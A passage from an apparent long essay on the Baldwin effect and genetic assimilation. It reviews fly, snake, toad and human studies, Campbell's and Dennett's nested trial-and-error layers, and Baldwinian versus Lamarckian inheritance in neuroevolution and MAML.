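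In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) report the most direct test of how learning affects the evolution of an innate behavior. They studied where female fruit flies lay their eggs to find out whether learning ability would still evolve if the same choice was always right, and how a chance to learn would affect the innate preference.

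The flies could lay eggs on an orange-flavored medium or a pineapple-flavored one. In some populations only eggs laid on orange were used to breed the next generation, and in others only eggs laid on pineapple. For half of the populations in each group, Mery and Kawecki first let the flies learn which medium to avoid by adding quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid, to the medium whose eggs would be discarded. They then offered both media without quinine and collected the eggs. The other populations made the same choice without this training. To measure innate preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies that had never been trained.

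Populations that could learn evolved a stronger innate preference for orange than populations that could not when orange was the right choice, but learning seems to have held back the innate preference for pineapple when pineapple was right.

The fitness-ratio condition of Paenke and colleagues allows for both outcomes. Perhaps the orange lesson was most helpful to flies that already leaned toward orange, while the pineapple lesson mainly helped flies that leaned the wrong way. To check this, researchers would need to measure how much flies with different innate preferences gained from each lesson.

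The experiment is closer to the Baldwin effect than any of the work on wings, because the flies learned and their learning affected which genes spread. But it doesn't show the whole process. Both fruits were familiar kinds of food on which untrained flies would lay some eggs, so the preference didn't begin as a purely learned habit. The trained flies also kept learning after their innate preference had changed.

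### Evolving what is easy to learn

Selection can also make a readiness to learn innate. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this in *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning* (2014). Psychologists call it "prepared learning" when animals learn some associations much more easily than others. Rats, for example, readily connect a taste with later sickness but rarely connect a light with it.

Dunlap and Stephens again let flies choose where to lay eggs after an experience with quinine. The medium had both a color and an odor, and the experimenters controlled how reliably quinine's pairing with each predicted which eggs would be used to breed the next generation. In some populations the odor was a good guide and the color was not, while in others the color was the better guide.

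After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odor had been reliable and color unreliable learned more readily when quinine was paired with odor and less readily when it was paired with color. They had inherited a tendency to give one kind of cue more weight than another, rather than a preference for a particular medium. Experience still determined which medium they chose.

This is the best experimental example of partial assimilation in behavior. But the flies could learn from both color and odor at the start, so the experiment shows how selection adjusts an ability to learn, not how it replaces one.

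Evolved preferences can in turn affect learning. Lee (2022), in *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference*, studied overshadowing in flies from populations that had evolved different egg-laying preferences. Overshadowing occurs when an animal meets two cues together and learns mainly about the more noticeable one. Lee found that the populations' evolutionary history, or the innate bias that resulted from it, affected what the flies learned when they met two cues together.

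### Learned preferences in untrained offspring

Gowri and Monteiro review several cases in which animals appear to pass on learned preferences within a single generation. When fruit flies were trained to associate an odor with sugar, their untrained offspring and grandoffspring were slightly more attracted to that odor. Caterpillars of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* that ate food with an unfamiliar odor learned to prefer it, and their offspring preferred it too. Females of the same species that met a new blend of male scents early in life came to prefer it, and the next generation inherited that preference.

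In these experiments, the parent's experience seems to alter the offspring directly, without selection. If so, these are cases of Lamarckian inheritance, though they can easily be mistaken for a fast Baldwin effect. Nobody knows how this would work in insects. In mice and worms, small RNA molecules that reach the sperm or eggs seem to carry some of the information. Bard is skeptical that such effects matter much for the evolution of anatomy, and notes that in mice most of the chemical marks on DNA disappear in early germ cells.

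Experimenters exposed five successive generations of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to a new odor in their food, and their descendants moved toward that odor for the next 40 generations without further exposure. Gowri and Monteiro describe this as genetic assimilation. That seems premature, because their account mentions no selection of the worms that responded most, and laboratory strains, which mostly fertilize themselves, have very little genetic variation for selection to act on. A lasting epigenetic change would better fit what they describe. Experiments on learning and evolution therefore need to rule out epigenetic inheritance, for instance by raising the animals for several generations without training before testing what is innate.

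### Snakes and toads in the wild

Researchers can't usually watch assimilation happen in nature, so they compare populations that seem to be at different stages. Australian tiger snakes colonized islands at different times, from less than 30 to more than 9,000 years ago. On some of these islands prey is large, so a large head is useful because snakes swallow their prey whole. In *Genetic Assimilation and the Postcolonization Erosion of Phenotypic Plasticity in Island Tiger Snakes* (2009), Fabien Aubret and Richard Shine raised young snakes on prey of different sizes.

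Snakes from recently established populations grew larger heads if they ate larger prey, while snakes from older populations had large heads whatever they ate. Genetic assimilation predicts this pattern, which suggests that the change takes no more than a few thousand years. But nobody measured the ancestors of the older populations, so Aubret and Shine had to assume that those ancestors were as plastic as snakes on recently colonized islands are today. Differences between the islands other than age could also explain the pattern.

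Spadefoot toads provide better evidence about ancestral plasticity. Tadpoles of the genus *Spea* usually develop into omnivores with small jaws, but those that eat shrimp or other tadpoles can become carnivores with large jaw muscles and short guts. Tadpoles of the related genus *Scaphiopus* don't develop this carnivore form. In *Morphological Novelty Emerges from Pre-existing Phenotypic Plasticity* (2018), Nicholas Levis, Andrew Isdaner and David Pfennig reported that feeding them shrimp still altered their development. The ancestors of *Spea* probably resembled *Scaphiopus* in this respect, so some response to diet probably existed before the specialized carnivore form evolved.

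Later fixation is visible within *Spea*. The plains spadefoot produces both forms where it lives alone, but mostly carnivores where it shares ponds with a competing species. This fits the idea that competition favored one form long enough to reduce plasticity. The evidence again comes from comparing living populations, not from following one through time, and a living relative is only a stand-in for an ancestor.

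Well-chosen examples also don't show much about how common genetic assimilation is. In 2023, Piaopiao Chen and Jianzhi Zhang analyzed gene activity in populations adapting to new environments and found that assimilation was rare. Their result concerns the activity of individual genes, so assimilation may be more common in complex traits or behavior, but it is a reason not to assume that an innate trait was once plastic.

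### From learned behavior to innate behavior

The table divides the full Baldwin sequence into steps and gives the best evidence for each.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Animals differ genetically in learning and in innate preference | Inbred lines of flies | Observed |
| Learning changes how an innate preference evolves | Egg-laying on orange or pineapple | Observed, with opposite effects in the two directions |
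| Selection builds in a readiness to learn | Flies with a reliable color or odor | Observed |
| An induced trait comes to appear without its trigger | Crossveinless, bithorax and extra-vein flies | Observed for anatomy, under artificial selection |
| The same happens to a plastic trait in the wild | Tiger snakes and spadefoot toads | Inferred from comparisons between populations |
| A behavior that every animal had to learn becomes innate through selection | None | Inferred from the other steps and from models |

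The woodpecker finch belongs in the last row. Its tool use looks like a partly assimilated skill, but it would look the same today if the skill had never been fully learned and had evolved with a little practice from the beginning.

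## How do selection, learning and culture work as layers of trial and error?

The Baldwin effect involves two processes of trial and error, one inside the other. Evolution tries out genotypes over many generations, while each animal tries out behaviors during its life. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 and 1974 that there are many more such layers, and that a higher layer replaces a slow, dangerous test with a faster, safer one. Human culture is one of these layers, and it can create or remove selection on genes.

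### Campbell's nested tests

Campbell reasoned that people who go beyond what they already know can't tell in advance which attempt will succeed, so new knowledge requires "blind variation and selective retention". Some process produces variants with no advance information about which are good, a test eliminates the bad ones, and heredity or memory preserves the rest.

Natural selection fits this description. Most animals learn that fire is dangerous without dying in it, because a burn hurts and they avoid whatever hurt them. Campbell called pain in this role a vicarious selector, a test that stands in for another test. Callebaut and Riedl (1997), in a special issue of *Evolution and Cognition*, quote the explanation that natural selection has shaped reward and punishment so that learning normally favors behavior that helps an animal survive and reproduce.

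Perception and thought can replace riskier tests too. A bat can detect a cave wall by sending out pulses of sound instead of flying into it. A person can picture a jump and decide against it. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an organism can use retained knowledge to reject new trials before the environment does, so later trials need not be blind.

The selectors also vary and undergo selection, which is why Campbell described a nested hierarchy. For example, animals differ genetically in what they find painful, and those that feel pain when injured tend to survive. In 1974 Campbell listed ten levels, from the blind movements of simple organisms to science.

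### Dennett's tower and the search for safe food

The philosopher Daniel Dennett simplified this picture in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) into a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" with four floors. Creatures on each floor keep the abilities of those below. Finding safe food illustrates what each floor adds.

Darwinian creatures have fixed designs. Suppose some caterpillars hatch with a taste for a poisonous leaf and others with a dislike of it. The first group dies and the second passes on its genes, but no caterpillar learns anything. Survival is the bottom test, so there is no lower test that could give a different result. However, genes that passed it before may fail when a new plant arrives.

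Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards. A rat nibbles an unfamiliar food and, if it then feels sick, avoids that food later. Rewards and sickness are imperfect guides to what helps an animal survive. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, and lead can poison an animal too slowly for it to learn which food was to blame. A rat that catches an infection after eating a harmless food may avoid that food from then on.

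Popperian creatures try out actions in imagination, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper said, lets their hypotheses die in their place. An ape that was once sick after eating red berries might reject a similar fruit without tasting it. Cziko's *The Development and Functioning of Thought* describes Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with food that was visible but out of reach. Chimpanzees often paused and then carried out a solution in one smooth run, such as raking in a banana with a stick. Chickens got around a barrier only when they frantically moved about and happened to reach a spot where they could see the way. Imagined trials can mislead when the mental model behind them is wrong. A hiker who assumes that any berry birds eat is safe may be poisoned, because birds eat some berries that are toxic to people.

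Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools and concepts from their culture. One example in Heyes (2020) is the removal of cyanide from cassava, a staple root in much of the tropics. One person would find it hard to work out the full procedure, because boiling can remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness yet leave enough cyanide to cause harm years later. But culture can also preserve mistakes, such as a taboo on a good food, because people may copy what respected elders do whether or not it works.

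| Creature | What varies | What selects | What is kept | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Genotypes | Survival and reproduction | Genes | Generations |
| Skinnerian | Actions | Reward and punishment | Habits and associations | Minutes to days |
| Popperian | Imagined actions | Predictions from a mental model | A plan | Seconds |
| Gregorian | Tools, words and methods | Usefulness, ease of learning, prestige | Artifacts and shared practices | Minutes to copy, sometimes generations to develop |

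Each layer tests solutions faster than the one below it, except culture, the top layer. Culture can accumulate solutions that take longer than a lifetime to find, which also gives genes time to respond to it.

### The price of learning by selection

Selection, the bottom layer, is slow because its only feedback is that some organisms reproduce more than others. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura related the information gained through selection to the growth a population loses while it adapts.

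Suppose one bacterium in 1,000 carries a mutation that makes it grow faster, and the population can grow without limit. Eventually almost all the bacteria descend from the original mutants. The population is then 1,000 times smaller than it would have been if every bacterium had carried the mutation from the start. The logarithm of this shortfall is −ln p, where p is the mutation's starting frequency. Here it is 6.9 natural units, or about 10 bits. *Fruit of Preterition* calls this the allele's surprisal, since rarer alleles have more of it. A larger advantage shortens the process but doesn't change the shortfall. With an advantage of 5% per generation, the mutation needs about 280 generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population.

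As the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out, this is a loss only in comparison with a population that was already adapted. The bacteria still do better than they would have without the mutation.

McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, found that Kimura's model didn't fit selection experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They replaced his measure with regret, a concept from the mathematics of learning. Regret compares an evolving lineage with a fixed mix of types that goes through the same sequence of environments. If wet and dry years alternate, for example, no fixed mix suits every year perfectly. Regret leaves out this unavoidable mismatch and counts only the extra shortfall from selection being gradual.

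McGee and colleagues proved that the information gained can't exceed the regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily or a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Their experiments agreed with these limits. They also showed that selection approaches the best possible performance on this problem in the long run, and that in variable environments it gains information more efficiently than comparable processes.

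Selection makes good use of the information in births and deaths, but it gains that information only when some individuals die or leave fewer offspring than others. A rat that learns which of two equally suspicious foods is poisonous gains one bit of information and may be sick for only an afternoon. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, similarly argues that information can pass from the environment into the genome only at a limited rate, and that learning gets around this limit.

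### Milk and the genes for digesting it

Dairying is the standard example of culture creating stable selection on genes. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. When people began to keep animals and drink their raw milk, adults who could still digest lactose had an advantage, so genetic variants that keep the enzyme lactase active became more common. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) gives yam farming as another example. In some places farmers cleared forest to grow yams, malaria-carrying mosquitoes thrived on the cleared land, and selection favored resistance to malaria.

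In both cases, learned behavior guided selection but did not become innate. Children still have to learn how to milk a cow. The genes that spread made an existing practice more useful or protected people from its side effects.

Culture can also shield genes from selection. People live in the Arctic with only modest biological adaptations because they have clothes and shelter. Dairying peoples can ferment milk into yogurt or cheese, which contains less lactose, so a lack of lactase matters less. This may be one reason the genetic change lagged behind dairying. Richard Evershed and colleagues reported in 2022 that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before lactase persistence became common, and that famine and disease explain its spread better than the amount of milk people used.

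### Can genes keep up with language?

Unlike milk, which contains lactose in every generation, languages keep changing. The best-known dispute about the Baldwin effect in humans is whether genes could adapt to them.

Noam Chomsky proposed that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of abstract principles that all languages share. In 1990 Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom suggested that early speakers had to learn these principles and that the Baldwin effect later made them innate. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon also argued that brains and language evolved together. He expected brains to adapt to the constant demands of using symbols, but doubted that particular grammatical rules lasted long enough to become innate.

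Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009), in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution*, reject most of this coevolution. They argue that the genetic basis of language is mostly older than language, and that languages evolved to fit the human brain. Experiments that Smith reviews show how this can happen. Volunteers learned made-up names for objects and reproduced them for the next person to learn. When they only had to remember the names, the language lost words until those left no longer distinguished the objects. When they also had to communicate with a partner, the names gradually acquired parts with separate meanings. The language became easier to learn and remained useful, without any change in genes.

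In *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*, Christiansen, Reali and Chater adapted Hinton and Nowlan's model to test whether genes can follow a changing language. Their language has 20 features, each 0 or 1. Each of 100 learners has one gene per feature, which favors 0, favors 1 or is neutral. Learners guess until they have every feature right, and the fastest half reproduce. With a fixed language, more than 95% of the successful learners' genes matched it after 51 generations. In other runs, the language changed at random at ten times the mutation rate. The genes then came to match the language only if they determined at least half of the direction of its change, and even then the match took 835 generations.

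The result depends partly on how the model penalizes a wrong bias. As Smith explains, a neutral learner needs two guesses on average to get a feature right. A learner with an 80% bias toward one value needs 1.25 guesses if the bias is correct and 5 if it is wrong. The bias saves 0.75 guesses or adds 3, so it helps only if it is correct more than 80% of the time. By the same calculation, the 95% bias that Christiansen and colleagues used must be correct more than 95% of the time. In the earlier example of an animal choosing between two foods, a bias helped if it was right more than half the time, because being wrong added only two trials.

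de Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, found that rapid cultural change does make genetic adaptation less likely, but that this effect weakens in larger populations and when genes have more influence on culture. According to Smith, once they removed the extra penalty for a wrong bias, moderate rates of language change often made little difference. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* lists other reasons for doubt, including that selection can act quickly if a population has enough variation. The speed of language change is therefore a real obstacle, but how serious it is depends on assumptions that nobody has measured for early human languages.

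Living people provide more direct evidence. The ancestors of Warlpiri speakers in Australia separated from those of Indo-European speakers at least 40,000 years ago. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer point out in *Sinking In* that if genes had adapted to local grammars, Warlpiri speakers should find English unusually hard to learn, and they don't. This counts strongly against innate rules that differ between languages, but it can't rule out adaptation to features that all languages have always shared. Heyes and colleagues reply that the Baldwin effect was meant to explain why such features are universal, so we can't assume that they already were.

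That reply doesn't apply to features that stay the same because they are useful. In a second simulation by Christiansen and colleagues, learners earned points by communicating, and features that helped them communicate became innate within 33 to 269 generations, even though all the genes were neutral at first. The abilities Christiansen and colleagues have in mind include learning a large vocabulary, which helps in any language.

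Culture may also stop a useful bias from becoming a rigid rule. Smith describes a model in which each learner combines an inborn bias with the sentences it hears and adopts the more probable of two languages. A slight bias in the population is enough to make one language spread, and selection then favors learners biased toward it. But once everyone speaks that language, children hear so much evidence for it that a child whose inborn bias gives it a 60% probability learns it as reliably as one whose bias gives it 99%. Selection then no longer favors the stronger bias. Through this same hiding effect, a universal feature of language can have only a weak innate bias behind it.

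### Which parts of a skill become innate

Heyes and colleagues propose that the peripheral parts of a skill come under genetic control more readily than the central parts. They count perception, attention, motivation and the control of movement as peripheral. The central parts are the learning, memory and inference that connect what an animal perceives to what it does.

One of their main examples is food aversion in rats, the standard case of prepared learning. John Garcia's experiments in the 1960s suggested that rats have a special mechanism for connecting tastes with sickness, but later experiments found that they can connect other signals with sickness too. Rats react with disgust to anything that predicts nausea and freeze at anything that predicts pain, whether or not the signal is a taste. Heyes and colleagues conclude that evolution specialized the rats' reactions and left the learning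 mechanism largely unchanged.

They interpret fear of snakes in a similar way. People don't reliably learn to fear snakes faster than other things, but snakes attract their attention without training. When infants aged six to nine months watch snakes, their heart rate drops more than when they watch elephants, which is a sign of attention rather than fear.

Imitation may follow the same pattern. A 2016 study of more than 100 newborns in Brisbane tested nine actions and found no imitation of any of them, although earlier studies had reported that newborns copy facial expressions. Babies pay special attention to faces and hands, and humans are more motivated than chimpanzees to take part in social activities. Both tendencies would help children learn to imitate. Heyes and colleagues expect genes to have adapted to the physical demands of speech, such as fine control of the tongue and breath,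 which are much the same in every spoken language.

The conditions for assimilation may explain this. A small genetic change can make a baby look at hands a little longer, and the extra attention helps with many tasks. A dedicated mechanism for imitation would probably require several coordinated changes, and children can learn to imitate without one. Heyes (2018) calls imitation, mind reading and language "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking shaped by culture rather than genes. Critics object that such useful gadgets should have become innate by now. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, which concerns how people learn and apply social norms, offers the answer that learning the gadgets from others may have taken little effort.

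The evidence that learning has innate peripheral supports is stronger than the evidence that it has no innate central mechanisms. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that the rat studies can't rule out central specialization, and those studies don't show that the special reactions began as learned ones. Experiments with flies show that selection can act on learning, but not which part of it changes. After 45 generations of selection for avoiding flavors paired with quinine, flies learned faster even with new flavors such as tomato and apple. This may be because they learned better or only because they tasted quinine more keenly.

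Heyes and colleagues suggest an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. Flies would live where color predicts quinine but not temperature, while flavor predicts temperature but not quinine. The change would have to be central if their descendants became better at learning only those two pairings, and it would be peripheral if they became better at learning about both colors and flavors whatever the outcome.

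### Are the layers separate mechanisms?

The boundary between the Darwinian floor and the others is sharp, because genes store the results of selection, but animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. Campbell drew a similar line in his last paper, where he reserved the word "knowledge" for the products of vicarious processes such as perception, learning and science, and no longer applied it to bodily adaptations.

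The boundary between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures is much less clear. Rats often pause at a fork in a maze and look both ways. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from brain cells that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place, and found that during these pauses the cells represented first one path ahead and then the other. So an animal that learns by reward also seems to consider its options.

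Slow trial and error can also produce a faster kind of learning. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between two new objects, only one of which brought a reward, and received a new pair every six trials. Over many pairs, the monkeys slowly learned a rule that let them guess on the first trial with a new pair and choose correctly from the second trial on.

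Wang describes learning as nested time scales, in which each slower process supplies assumptions that speed up learning in the faster one. For example, rats inherit a tendency to form brain cells that represent places, but they must learn each particular map. This account fits the evidence better than a division into four separate kinds of creature, because it allows any number of intermediate scales.

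The Gregorian floor mostly adds material to the other floors rather than a new kind of test. A cook can use ideas learned from others to imagine a new way of preparing cassava, and then taste the result. Skills can also move from a tool to its user. Some people who practice on an abacus learn to calculate by picturing one, much as training can move a skill from an external tool into a network's weights.

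### Does "generate and test" describe learning by small corrections?

Campbell claimed that blind variation and selective retention underlie "all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory* discusses the objection that this is true by definition. If an attempt turns out to be well aimed, a defender can always say that it relied on earlier knowledge, and that the earlier knowledge came from blind trials. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, says the dispute has lasted partly because neither side defined blindness. Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree, describing each idea by how likely a person was to produce it, how useful it proved, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness.

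Some learning corrects a single estimate instead of selecting among competing variants. In a common model of animal learning, a rat's estimate V of a food's value changes after each meal to V + a(r − V), where r is how good the meal was and a is a small fraction. If V starts at 0, r is always 1 and a is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27. The rat may still choose which foods to eat by trial and error.

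Natural selection is also gradual, but it requires competing types. A type's new share of the population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form, with hypotheses in place of types and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in place of fitness. Selection can change only the shares of types already present, so new types must come from mutation or recombination.

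The amount of information in the error signal also matters. In another of Cziko's examples, a child calls a butterfly a bird, and the child's father says it is a butterfly. The child learns that the answer was wrong but not why, and has to guess whether the important difference is color, size or something else. Gradient descent involves no such guessing, because it calculates which way to change every weight.

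The difference is large in a big network. Suppose the error slopes evenly in one direction, and a blind process takes steps of fixed length in random directions, keeping only those that reduce the error. With n weights, it needs about 2.5√n trials to make as much progress as one gradient step of the same length, or about 25 trials for 100 weights and 2,500 for a million. A network trained by gradient descent learns by calculated corrections, even if people discovered the method by trial and error. Campbell could point to that discovery, which may explain where the method came from but not how the network learns.

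## What happens when evolution and gradient descent shape the same network?

Evolution can set a network's starting weights while gradient descent adjusts them during the network's lifetime. What evolves depends largely on whether offspring inherit the starting weights or the adjusted ones. If they inherit the starting weights, evolution can produce networks that learn quickly but perform no better at birth than untrained ones.

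### Three inheritance regimes

Every regime repeats the same loop:

1. Copy the inherited weights of successful parents, with small random changes, to make new networks.
2. Train each network, if the regime includes learning.
3. Measure each network's fitness.
4. Choose the fittest networks as the next parents.

Let g be a network's inherited weights, T(g) its weights after training, and F the fitness that a set of weights produces.

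| Regime | Fitness | What offspring inherit, before mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | F(g) | g |
| Baldwinian | F(T(g)) | g |
| Lamarckian | F(T(g)) | T(g) |

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) gives pseudocode in which the Lamarckian regime has one instruction that the Baldwinian regime lacks, which overwrites the inherited solution with the improved one. Keesing and Stork's letter-reading networks followed the Baldwinian regime. Using that regime doesn't guarantee a Baldwin effect, let alone genetic assimilation, which would show up as better performance before training.

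### Copying what a network has learned

Lamarckian copying has to work backward from a trained network to the genes that would have produced it. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that this is hard if each gene influences many connections. The function from genes through development and learning to the adapted organism is then non-linear and partly random, so even if we know how the network should change, it is hard to compute the genetic change that would produce that result.

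There may be no setting of the genes that produces the trained network. If 100 genes determine 10,000 weights and training adjusts every weight separately, such a setting almost certainly doesn't exist.

Translating learned changes back into the genome is easy if the genome is simply the list of weights, because gradient descent changes the same numbers that offspring inherit, and a computer can copy them directly. Turney warned that many early Lamarckian programs made this translation look trivial in general because they didn't distinguish genotype from phenotype. Benito and colleagues point out that in evolutionary robotics the genome often describes how to build a robot, and translating improvements back into it is a hard design problem and sometimes impossible. Copying the results of a search into a network's weights is also less direct, because a search produces better answers rather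 than better weights.

### MAML, a gradient-based relative

Gradient descent can also take over evolution's part of the work. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method that finds starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Let L_i(θ) be the network's error on task i with weights θ. One training step of size α changes the weights to

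θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ).

MAML looks for the starting weights that minimize the total error after this step:

min over θ of Σ_i L_i(θ − α∇L_i(θ)).

MAML computes the error using the trained weights θ_i′, but its outer loop updates θ, the weights before training. It discards θ_i′ and starts each new task from θ. This is the Baldwinian arrangement, with low error after training in place of fitness.

To update θ, MAML must calculate how the error after training depends on the starting weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is (I − αH_i)∇L_i(θ_i′), where I is the identity matrix and H_i contains the second derivatives of L_i at θ. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient, and also tested a version that needs less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives. MAML therefore needs the derivative of the function from starting weights to trained weights,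 but not its inverse. Evolution needs neither, so it also works when the learning process has no usable derivative.

A network with a single weight θ illustrates which starting weights MAML selects. Suppose it faces two equally common tasks, with errors θ²/2 and (θ − 10)²/10. Without learning, the average error is lowest at θ = 1.7, close to the first task's optimum of 0, because error rises faster with distance from that optimum. With one training step of size 0.9, the best starting weight is 9.3, close to the second task's optimum of 10. The step closes 90% of the distance to the optimum on the first task but only 18% on the second, so it is better to start near the optimum of the task that is slower to learn. This is another form of the hiding effect, and it agrees with the prediction that behaviors that are slow to learn become innate first.

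### Evolving a bias for learning

*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) replaced MAML's outer gradient with evolution. In the first experiment, a network had to learn a sine wave from ten points. The height and position of the wave varied, so no fixed network could fit every case. Each network took five training steps on each of 25 waves, and its fitness depended on its error on ten other points from each wave. Evolved starting weights eventually matched MAML's results and adapted faster than a network pretrained on many sine waves in the ordinary way. MAML needed less data in simple cases.

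The evolved network produced a sine wave even before training, which Fernando and colleagues interpret as assimilation of the shape that all the tasks share. This is weak evidence on its own, because the average of all the tasks' waves is also a sine wave, with an amplitude of about 1.6, and a network unable to learn would do best by producing that average. The network's fast adaptation is better evidence that evolution had prepared it to learn.

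They then compared all three regimes on a simulated cheetah that moved in two dimensions. Evolution set the network's starting weights, the settings of its learning algorithm and the motor forces for each of 12 actions. Fitness was the total reward over ten 30-second episodes, so a slow learner lost reward while it was learning.

In one task, the target speed rose by 0.2 with each episode. Lamarckian evolution did best, followed by Baldwinian and then Darwinian. In the other task, the cheetah had to run forward and backward in alternate episodes. Baldwinian evolution did best, and Lamarckian evolution did clearly worst because its cheetahs learned only to run backward.

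Lamarckian networks kept their learned weights from one episode to the next. Those weights are a good starting point if the target speed rises gradually, but a bad one if the direction reverses. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance suits narrow ranges of tasks, and Baldwinian inheritance suits broad or quickly changing ones.

The comparison can't show how much inheritance itself mattered, because Lamarckian networks carried their learning between episodes as well as passing it to their offspring, while Baldwinian networks returned to their inherited weights at the start of every episode. The direction result also rests on only five runs (two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian).

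In the direction task, evolution raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to between 0.005 and 0.01 in the Baldwinian populations and lowered it to about 0.00001 in the Lamarckian ones. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, selection reduces the need for learning because the same network is right in every generation. In the direction task, however, a cheetah born to run one way would fail in half its episodes, so selection in the Baldwinian populations favored faster learning and starting behavior that made learning easier. Evolution therefore fixed a bias for learning, a case of partial assimilation.

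### When discarding what was learned helps

Benito and colleagues proved that evolution on a landscape with many local peaks can be much faster when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, even though Lamarckian inheritance would save them from relearning it. Their proof concerns strings of n bits, divided into blocks of k bits, rather than neural networks. Fitness rises with the number of complete blocks of 1s, counted from the left, but each additional 1 in the first incomplete block lowers fitness until the block is complete. A parent produces one child at a time, and each bit flips with probability 1/n. "Learning" is a local search that keeps flipping whichever single bit improves fitness most.

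Suppose the first incomplete block is 0000. A Darwinian lineage can complete it only if one mutation flips all four bits. A Lamarckian lineage needs only three flips, because local search finds the fourth. If a mutation flips just one or two bits, local search turns them back to 0, and the offspring inherit 0000 again. In a Baldwinian lineage, local search also leads back to 0000, but the result is used only to measure fitness, and the child keeps its mutated bits. Blocks such as 0100 and 0110 therefore have the same fitness as 0000, and the lineage can drift among them until the block has three 1s.

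With 100 bits, a mutation flips all four of these bits about once in 100 million tries and at least three of them about once in 250,000. The Baldwinian lineage typically needs a few hundred tries. In general, the number of generations grows in proportion to n^(k+1) for Darwinian evolution, n^k for Lamarckian evolution and n² for Baldwinian evolution. The hiding effect causes this difference by masking the disadvantage of the intermediate steps.

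But local search takes computing time. If each step requires n fitness tests, Baldwinian evolution is slowest for blocks of two, ties with the others for blocks of three, and is fastest for blocks of four or more. In experiments on two standard graph problems, Baldwinian evolution beat Lamarckian evolution on five of six datasets for one problem and did about equally well on the other problem.

In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), networks that adjusted their own weights while performing control tasks did about equally well whether or not their offspring inherited the adjustments.

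The apparent value of Lamarckian inheritance also depends on what it is compared with. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, simulated creatures that learned when to rest, harvest or divide, and passed on part of what they had learned. Other populations inherited random changes of the same size. Populations that inherited learned changes filled 95% of their grid in all 20 runs. When random changes could affect behavior in any situation, populations did so in at most 2 of 20 runs. When random changes affected only the situations in which the parent had learned something, populations did so in 18 of 20 runs, but took 7,160 rounds on average, compared with 2,290 for learned changes. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from changing behavior in the relevant situations, and what the parents had learned mainly added speed.

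### Faster learning without better performance at birth

Evolution can speed up learning without making the skill innate. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved networks that had to learn the attributes of different items, for example that a canary can fly. Each of the 100 networks in a generation trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The three with the lowest error became parents, and their offspring inherited the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes.

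Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error before training stayed flat or rose, but the training they needed to exceed 99% accuracy fell from 1,597 epochs to 148. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the evolved networks kept the pole up for 5 time steps on average. Untrained networks kept it up for 7, and networks optimized by evolution alone or gradient descent alone reached the maximum of 1,000.

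The lack of innate skill makes sense, because selection counted only the error after training. As in Mayley's simulation without a fitness penalty for learning, innate skill gave no advantage in itself. Selection could still favor faster learning, since even the final networks needed 148 epochs of training and got only 100.

Some of the speedup may come from mutation enlarging the weights rather than from selection. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and networks with such small weights often learn slowly at first. Each mutation had a standard deviation of 0.01, so after 4,000 generations the weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 even if parents were chosen at random. Networks that had gone through the same mutations without selection would be a useful comparison. The result of 148 epochs had no variation, which suggests that every measurement started from the same evolved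 network.

Evolution also did not save any computing. The experiment used about 40 million epochs of training to make a later run 1,449 epochs shorter. This much training is worthwhile only if many later networks can use the same starting weights, just as many animals can benefit from the evolution of their species.

### Learning and variety in chess

In *Personality Requires Struggle*, Resendez Prado (2026) examined whether learning makes evolved networks more alike. A fixed chess program proposed moves, and a controller made of eight small evolved networks adjusted the program's preferences. In ten runs, the controllers learned during each game through a simple rule that changed connections according to their activity and a reward. Offspring did not inherit these changes, so the setup was Baldwinian, though the learning rule was not gradient descent. In ten other runs, the controllers did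 not learn. Each run had 20 controllers and lasted 50 generations.

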